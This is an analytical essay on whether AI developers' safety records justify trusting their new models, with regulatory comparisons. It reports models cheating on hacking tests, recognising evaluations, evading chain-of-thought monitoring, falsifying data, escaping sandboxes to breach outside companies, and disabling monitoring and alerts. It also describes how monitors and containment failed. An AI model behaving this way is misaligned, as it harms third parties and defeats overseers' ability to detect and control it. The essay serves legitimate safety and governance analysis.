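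Improvements can also reverse. Astra resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) much better than Sol did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports regressions in jailbreak resistance in the next generation. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the new models refuse.

Some behaviour does carry over. In separate AISI tests, models could cheat at hacking exercises by using forbidden shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If AISI ran each model a similar number of times, differences that small could easily be chance. But between GPT-5.5 and Sol, cheating hardly changed while supply-chain attacks rose from zero to 6.3 per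 cent. The earlier models' results gave no obvious way to predict which behaviour would be stable.

A record can also be clean because the model wasn't capable of doing the harm. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol did not take control of the network in any run, while Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

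A real company would be harder to attack. The models had their safeguards disabled and faced no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, a defender could have learned nothing from Sol's failures about what the next model could do to the same network.

### Evaluation awareness and harder monitoring

Testing the successor directly can make up for the limits of its predecessor's record only if the successor behaves in tests as it would in use. That assumption is doubtful because the successor may recognize that it is being tested.

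In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent for the mixture of models that did the original work. The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge model asked to pick the real version of a task from a pair chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart.

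In Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples mentioned being tested, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest effort, the figure was 50.6 per cent. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had three days for its testing, did not think the low rates were substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

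Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt, the 29.2 per cent figure overstates the danger. But AISI notes that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions.

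OpenAI tried to account for the models' awareness of being tested by leaving out every task in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is sensible, but it misses any case in which a model suspected a test without writing that down.

An unwritten suspicion could greatly change the result of the earlier calculation, in which 3,000 clean tasks reduced a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous successor to about 0.5 per cent. If half of the possible dangerous successors would behave well whenever they were tested, the same 3,000 tasks would reduce that 10 per cent only to about 5.5 per cent. No number of further tests could bring it below about 5.3 per cent. To lower it further, the developer would need another kind of evidence, such as an examination of what happens inside the model.

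Monitoring in real use could help catch what tests miss. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's. It is less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* stresses that most of the evidence comes from such instructed tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI released Astra partly on that basis.

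Weaker monitoring also makes a clean record less informative. If a monitor catches a fraction *d* of failures, then *n* tasks without an alarm imply a failure rate below about 3/(*nd*). After three million such tasks, this limit is 1.1 failures per million if the monitor catches 90 per cent of failures, but 3.3 per million if it catches 30 per cent. The developer also has to know *d*, which is hard to estimate for failures that a model conceals.

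The trend continued in November, when OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, while scoring about the same on most alignment evaluations. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That seems right in the sense that the scores are now weaker evidence of safety, though the model itself may be no less safe. OpenAI had already warned in GPT-6 Astra's card that further declines of this kind would soon leave it much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour.

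### Releasing in stages

Supporters of wider permission can answer much of this by pointing out that a developer need not infer anything from the old model if it can release the new one to a few users, watch what happens and then widen access. Driverless taxi companies such as Waymo have expanded their services gradually, and OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, at first restricting its use inside the company and then giving more staff access. On 3 September it began giving access to a limited set of organisations, and planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

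Bloomfield and Rushby explain why the approach, which they call bootstrapping, can work. A system may need a billion safe hours over its lifetime, but in its first year only a few copies will run, for perhaps 100,000 hours in total. Engineers with strong confidence in the design can justify that much use after 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's experience then supports wider use in the second, and so on.

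How much a safe record supports trust in a more capable successor depends on the confidence that comes from understanding the design. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, criticises bootstrapping that rests on tests and accumulated experience alone, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not dispute his criticism. Early users also run a higher risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical if the initial risk is tolerable, but with AI some of the risk may fall on people who never chose to be early users.

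Even without that confidence, a limited release can reveal a good deal. Customers supply representative tasks, which testers can only guess at, and they find weaknesses and uses that nobody at the company imagined. Real use may also give a model fewer cues that suggest a test. OpenAI used what it learned from Astra's internal deployment to design the monitoring for the public release. Problems found early can also lead a company to stop a release altogether, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

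A small trial will usually miss rare harms. If a model does something disastrous once in 10 million tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If the same model handled 100 million tasks a day, it would do it about ten times a day. The trial's users may also be unrepresentative, since a developer will tend to choose organisations it trusts, and criminals will get access only later. OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap between its staff's coding tasks and outside use.

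Other harms take too long to appear. An agent might introduce a flaw into a program that nobody exploits until the following year, and someone using a model to develop a weapon could need months. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so any harm that took longer would not show up before the next model was ready. Repairs also complicate the record. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and fixing faults makes a system substantially safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. But developers often repair an AI model by training it further, which changes the design and makes part of the old record obsolete.

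If a failure is severe enough, there may be no chance to learn from it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, very tentatively, that existential risks might call for a failure rate of one in a trillion, which no trial could come close to demonstrating. They would instead monitor for near misses, so that people can intervene before a system reaches a critical stage.

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so a limited release may well produce some, but inferring the risk of disaster from them is harder. If one attempted break-out in 1,000 led to a catastrophe with the old model, the proportion could be much higher with a successor that is better at breaking out. A regulator could reasonably halt the expansion after a near miss, but a trial without one would be weak grounds for continuing. Each stage would also have to last long enough for the harms in question to appear. The few days between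 Astra's first outside users and its planned general release were long enough to reveal only common, fast-acting failures.

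## Do AI developers keep to their safety policies when it costs them?

A staged release protects people only if the developer stops when something goes wrong, and stopping is expensive. Most safety promises are likewise easy to make, and outsiders learn about a company's integrity later, when keeping its promises means losing time or money.

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team that would study how to control AI systems more capable than people. Its other researchers needed the same computers to build products. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports his complaints that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI closed the team the same week and spread its work across the company. Outsiders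 could not check how much computing power the team had received, so they had to rely on accounts from people such as Leike.

### Why costly acts are better evidence

If a developer weighs only what it would lose by keeping a safety promise, how much it values the safety that the promise protects, and the damage it expects from customers, investors and governments if it breaks the promise, it will keep the promise when the loss is smaller than the other two combined. A developer loses almost nothing by announcing a policy, so even one with no interest in safety will do it. But if a developer gives up something large when nobody would have punished it for going ahead, it must place a high value on the safety that the promise protects.

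A serious incident raises *R* because regulators ask questions and customers worry about their own systems. A developer that doesn't care about safety may therefore still pause to reassure them. Pausing before an incident would be better evidence of what the developer values.

Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. If a model failed a safety test that only its developer knew about, 90 per cent of careful developers would hold it back, and so would 30 per cent of careless ones. Someone who learns that a developer held its model back should raise their estimate that it is careful from 50 to 75 per cent. If the developer released the model instead, the estimate should fall to 12.5 per cent. After a public incident, perhaps 95 per cent of careful developers and 80 per cent of careless ones would pause, so a pause would raise the estimate only from 50 to 54 per cent.

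When a developer privately delays a release, outsiders usually hear about it from the company itself, which may have had commercial reasons for the delay. After a public incident, outsiders know at least something about what went wrong and can judge whether the response was proportionate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests so that the test would show their full ability. The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*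 (2026).

Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, which it said it had worked out the day before. The admission was prompt, but Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the test, understood what its agents had done.

It is less clear that OpenAI broke a specific promise. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It also concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI may therefore have followed its policy and still had the accident. On this evidence, the incident gives more reason to doubt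 OpenAI's competence than its integrity, though California's attorney general thinks it gives reason to doubt both.

### The pauses of August and September

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

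On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it tried out the safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the large run on 28 August. It described the "great cost and delays" of the new security work but gave no figure.

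The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI contained the breach, stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found several, escaping their sandboxes, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

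OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that would take more effort to exploit. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

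Both pauses followed incidents, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The September pause is somewhat better evidence of good faith, because the breach was small and OpenAI had already contained it. But after the Hugging Face incident, another escape would have been very damaging to the company, and the Federal Trade Commission was by then investigating AI developers.

### Models that OpenAI held back

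OpenAI also acted on test results before the models had caused any known harm. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. In its Preparedness Framework, this level includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as the framework requires, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

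This is the clearest case of OpenAI keeping a written promise even though this meant delaying Astra. It acted while still uncertain, accepting that the delay might prove unnecessary. OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. However, the company made the decision only 17 days after admitting responsibility for that attack, when ignoring its own framework would have been unusually risky. The delay was also short, as OpenAI began giving outside organisations access to Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

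OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as damage control. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks, as ITPro also notes. The cancellation was reported on 28 September. No outside body had demanded it, and OpenAI could have released the model with a warning.

OpenAI may still have had a commercial reason for the cancellation. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that does things they haven't authorised, so its safety and commercial interests partly overlapped. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on the market and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, so the cancellation probably cost it much less than abandoning a whole line of models would have.

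Anthropic made a similar sacrifice in August. On the 31st, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This too followed an embarrassment, the company's disclosure in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

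In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models' dangerous abilities outgrew its safeguards. It removed this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that a careful developer that paused development alone could make the world less safe, because companies with weaker protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. The argument depends on how others would respond. A lone pause might achieve little if other companies carried on as before, but it could achieve a great deal if some of them followed or if governments took it as a serious warning.

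OpenAI's experience suggests that a leading developer can withstand a training pause of a few weeks. Anthropic's argument is mainly about indefinite pauses, which nobody has tried.

Even if the argument is right, the new condition makes the promise much less valuable to outsiders. It binds a developer that has a large lead and can pause with little loss, but releases one that has rivals close behind and stands to lose the most. In terms of the earlier inequality, Anthropic would be bound mainly when *K* was small.

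By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause by themselves when danger approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asks outside experts to grade developers. The experts complained of a "moving goalpost", and one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems even when they are demonstrably unsafe. The changes to the pledges don't establish that, because a company can drop a promise to pause and still decide to pause when danger approaches.

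Anthropic published its change, so nobody had to infer it from the company's behaviour. But a developer that weakens a promise before it falls due never technically breaks it, so a count of broken promises will not include such changes.

### Telling the people affected

A promise to disclose problems also becomes harder to keep after something goes wrong. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that OpenAI and other developers often revealed that their agents had broken out only weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out.

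California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. ITPro lists the breach among a series of admissions that followed the Hugging Face incident, so at least three weeks passed before the public heard about it. Such a delay can cause harm, because an organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't fix the vulnerability, warn the people whose data it holds or check what else an intruder has accessed.

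On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI deserves credit for these disclosures, but their number also shows how much unauthorised activity there was to report. Many of the notices concerned events from before September, so they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI will now report new incidents faster.

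### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on it.

The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees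 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In the same memo, the leader endorsed the recommendations the three had made in an open letter, including continued work with outside researchers.

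The public evidence does not settle which side is right. All three researchers had criticised the pace or direction of AI development before their dismissal, which fits their explanation but also means that OpenAI had tolerated open criticism for some time. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang's account suggests that there was a real question about access to information, but not that it justified dismissal. An outside investigator with the personnel files and access logs could probably resolve the dispute.

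Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, but Zvi thinks its terms were narrower than Sam Altman's pledge to embedded evaluators required. The effect on OpenAI's remaining employees is harder to observe. They may now hesitate to show an evaluator something awkward, even if the company had good grounds for every dismissal.

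### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety and created a public nuisance, which under state law means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. His office claims the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

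Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, the number comes from OpenAI, which reported more than 80 cases of agents slipping out of its control in tests. Nobody has confirmed that all of these were cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this number or compare it with another developer's without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

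Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own publications. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If candid reports mostly lead to lawsuits, developers will have a reason to look less hard for incidents. But Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, so the company may have had little choice about some of what it told him.

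OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations, so this is a fair objection to treating OpenAI as uniquely careless. However, his response does not address the allegation that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

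The state is asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, so the court-ordered changes could matter far more. As of late November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

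### Scoring many companies at once

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had accepted eight voluntary commitments to the White House, mostly in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and answered them from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

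OpenAI scored 83.3 per cent, Anthropic 80 per cent and Google 76.7 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3 per cent.

The pattern across the commitments fits the idea that companies keep the cheap ones first. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the researchers' standard for sharing information with the government. On protecting model weights from theft the average was about 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent for this average, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

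The poor result on model weights could also reflect secrecy. A company can have excellent security and keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence. But secrecy can't explain why eight companies scored zero on offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws, because such a scheme works only if people know about it.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that undermined it. Many companies got full marks on labelling AI-generated pictures and sound because they made neither. The study also ended before the events of 2026, so OpenAI's high score is not evidence of how it would behave under that year's pressures.

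The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 addresses the separate question of how good developers' practices are. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey, and the final grades are averages of their judgements. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 out of 4. The highest grade the Future of Life Institute lists in the area that covers plans for preventing an existential catastrophe is a D+.

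OpenAI's 83 per cent and its C are compatible, because a company can do most of what it promised and still fall short of what experts think it should have promised. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades don't reflect the Hugging Face incident or the pauses that followed.

Some companies object to the index. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add safeguards suited to their own purposes. This objection is reasonable for ordinary business use but weaker for catastrophic misuse, since a malicious user will not add the safeguards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the December 2025 edition appeared, xAI replied only "Legacy media lies", apparently automatically, while Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models advanced.

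A better reason for caution is that several reviewers are prominent advocates of strong action on AI risk, and a panel with other views might have graded less harshly. Four companies, including Mistral and xAI, did not answer the survey, so some of their low marks may reflect missing information. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades.

### What each developer's record supports

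The table sets out the main cases. Some involve a formal promise and others only a general commitment to safety.

| Promise or commitment | Cost of keeping it | What the developer did | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for Superalignment | Computing power for products | Closed the team in 2024 after complaints of a shortage | Nobody outside |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Ground lost to rivals | Removed the pledge in February 2026 | Anyone can compare the published policies |
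| OpenAI: keep agents contained (August) | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | Paused, then resumed in stages | OpenAI only |
| OpenAI: slow a model that may be "Critical" | Delay to Astra | Slowed development, began release on 3 September | OpenAI only |
| Anthropic: test models safely | Several weeks of evaluations and some training | Halted both after breaches | Anthropic only |
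| OpenAI: keep agents contained (September) | 11 days of training its most capable models | Paused, repaired faults, resumed on 1 October | OpenAI's own tests |
| OpenAI: release only models that are safe enough | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled it | OpenAI only |
| OpenAI: disclose incidents openly | Embarrassment and legal risk | Often late before September, then over 100 notices | Outside researchers found some cases |
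| OpenAI: never dismiss staff for raising concerns | Tolerating critics who have inside knowledge | Dismissed three researchers, for disputed reasons | Nobody outside |

OpenAI's record supports a limited kind of trust. It has repeatedly accepted delays of days or weeks once it knew of a specific fault, and the GPT-6.1 Astra case suggests it can do so even when there has been no public disaster involving the model. Its record on openness is worse. Outsiders also cannot tell whether it would hold back a model that was safe enough to sell but carried a small risk of catastrophe.

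Anthropic has given outside evaluators more freedom than OpenAI has, and it gave up several weeks of work in August. But it withdrew the promise that would have been hardest to keep. Its good conduct so far therefore doesn't show whether it would stop in an emergency or decide that its rivals had left it no choice but to continue.

Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges, and there is less public evidence about what either has given up for safety. Neither Mistral nor DeepSeek has published a full safety framework, and judging companies only by the promises they break would favour those that never made any.

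Developers across the industry have been much more willing to pause briefly to make a specific repair than to keep open-ended pledges to stop. A regulator could reasonably expect a leading developer to pause for two weeks to fix a known hole in its sandbox, but the evidence gives little reason to expect the same developer to wait a year, while its competitors continue, for a safety problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

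## What leads regulators to widen or withdraw permission

A regulator that can rely on a developer to repair a known fault, but not to stop work for a year, could supervise it lightly most of the time and keep stronger powers in reserve. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite built a general theory on this idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted regulators to begin by cooperating with a company, get tougher if it took advantage of them, and relax again once it reformed.

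### How responsive regulation works

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. Officials do most of their work at the wide base, where they advise and persuade. A company that ignores them gets a warning, then a fine, then a prosecution, and at the top it loses its licence. The regulator should rarely need to go that far. But it must have the power and be willing to use it, because a company listens to advice more carefully when it knows that ignoring it will lead to penalties.

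The theory is a compromise between always punishing companies and only persuading them. Constant punishment antagonises companies that meant well and made a mistake, while cynical companies exploit a regulator that never punishes. A regulator that responds to what each company does avoids both problems, as long as it can find out what the company is doing.

Suppose a company would gain *G* by breaking a rule, the regulator would notice with probability *d*, and the company would then lose lighter treatment worth *V*. Breaking the rule pays when *G* > *dV*. If skipping a month of tests is worth $50 million and the regulator notices one violation in ten, the lighter treatment must be worth more than $500 million to deter the company.

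Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own safety rules, the regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. Many frontier developers have written such rules, and some American states now penalise companies for breaking them, though the states don't approve the rules first.

The British legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that climbing the enforcement pyramid one step at a time may be unsuitable when the risk is catastrophic. Because the first serious failure of the most capable AI models could be catastrophic, a regulator would have to start with something stronger than a friendly letter, which gives up part of the theory's appeal.

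### Waymo and Cruise in California

California has run something close to a graded system for driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. In June 2022 the Commission let Cruise, which General Motors controlled, charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles an hour.

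In August 2023 the Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars kept getting in the way of fire engines. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted in favour, acknowledged that the Commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. The Commission therefore based its decision largely on the companies' safety plans and their experience under narrower permits.

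A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Then, on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise showed officials a video of the crash the next day. The DMV said the video ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial use, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

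Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that staff had tried to play the full video but had internet trouble. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it, the firm found. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

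The DMV cited both safety and honesty, so we can't tell from this case how much each one counted. But concerns about honesty probably explain why the DMV suspended Cruise instead of restricting it. After the fire engine crash, the DMV had been satisfied with a smaller fleet. Cruise could also repair the software fault behind the dragging, and it issued a recall, but a regulator that doubts a company's account of a crash has little reason to accept its account of the repair.

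Waymo kept its permission, and in March 2024 the Commission let it expand to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. It also publishes detailed crash data. A 2025 study by its own employees covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had. Outsiders can check much of this, because federal rules require companies to report crashes. But a low average crash rate did not rule out a specific, dangerous fault, and in December 2025 Waymo had to recall its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Texas.

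The Commission gave both companies the same permission on the same day, and most of Waymo's evidence came afterwards, so it is too simple to say that Waymo earned its permission with data. The data may well have helped it keep and extend that permission.

### Approving the company instead of the product

Makers of medical software often want to update their products every few weeks, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices one at a time. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert to see whether it could examine a company first and then require less information about each product. It chose nine participants, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung.

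The FDA planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A company that did well could release low-risk software without prior review and get a shorter review of riskier software. In return, it would monitor how its products performed in use. The plan had two levels of approval. A company with little history in medical software could qualify for the lower level, but it needed a track record for the higher level, which gave it more freedom.

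The FDA's scheme comes closest of the three cases to what AI developers want. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith challenged it in 2018, asking what legal authority the FDA had for it and how the agency would measure something as vague as a company's culture.

The decisive obstacle was legal. American law required the FDA to judge devices, so during the pilot it had to put products through an existing review route as well as appraising the companies. The pilot attracted few suitable products. In its final report in September 2022, the FDA concluded that it could not put the approach into practice unless Congress changed the law.

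Pre-Cert ended before anyone found out whether well-run companies make safer software. The FDA's early tests mostly checked whether the new process collected enough information to support a decision. To test the central idea, the FDA would have had to rate many companies, follow their products for years and see whether the best-rated companies caused less harm, which nobody has done for AI developers either.

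### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf, an arrangement known as delegated certification. This is practical because Boeing employs far more specialists in its own aircraft than the FAA could. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated nearly 90% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single sensor gave false readings. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents. The FAA knew too little about the system to judge whether Boeing's safety assessment was adequate.

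In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee found in a September 2020 report that several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing later admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked.

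The FAA relied mainly on Boeing's process and its employees' candour. It trusted both partly because Boeing had built safe aircraft for decades. That record was real evidence about the company, but weak evidence about a flight-control system that had changed during development. An AI developer's record with earlier models may likewise be weak evidence about a new one.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must approve each individual who acts on its behalf and assign them an FAA adviser. Managers who interfere with these individuals face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Before delegating decisions about a new critical design feature, the FAA must also check the assumptions behind it, including how quickly pilots will react.

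The FAA's treatment of Boeing since then looks much like responsive regulation. In 2019 the agency took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX. After a panel blew off one in flight in January 2024, it capped production at 38 aircraft a month. In autumn 2025 it raised the cap to 42 and let Boeing carry out some of the final inspections again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors so that the agency can compare the results.

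### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer of the most capable models writes a safety framework, assesses each model against it and sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. It must normally bring in independent evaluators too.

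The European Commission gives companies some credit for signing the code, before it knows how well they will follow it. It has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that it may take their commitments into account when setting fines.

The code also lets a developer do less testing and skip the independent evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed in full. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences, so the rule does not cover more capable models. The developer must also know of no other change that would raise the risk.

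### State laws in America

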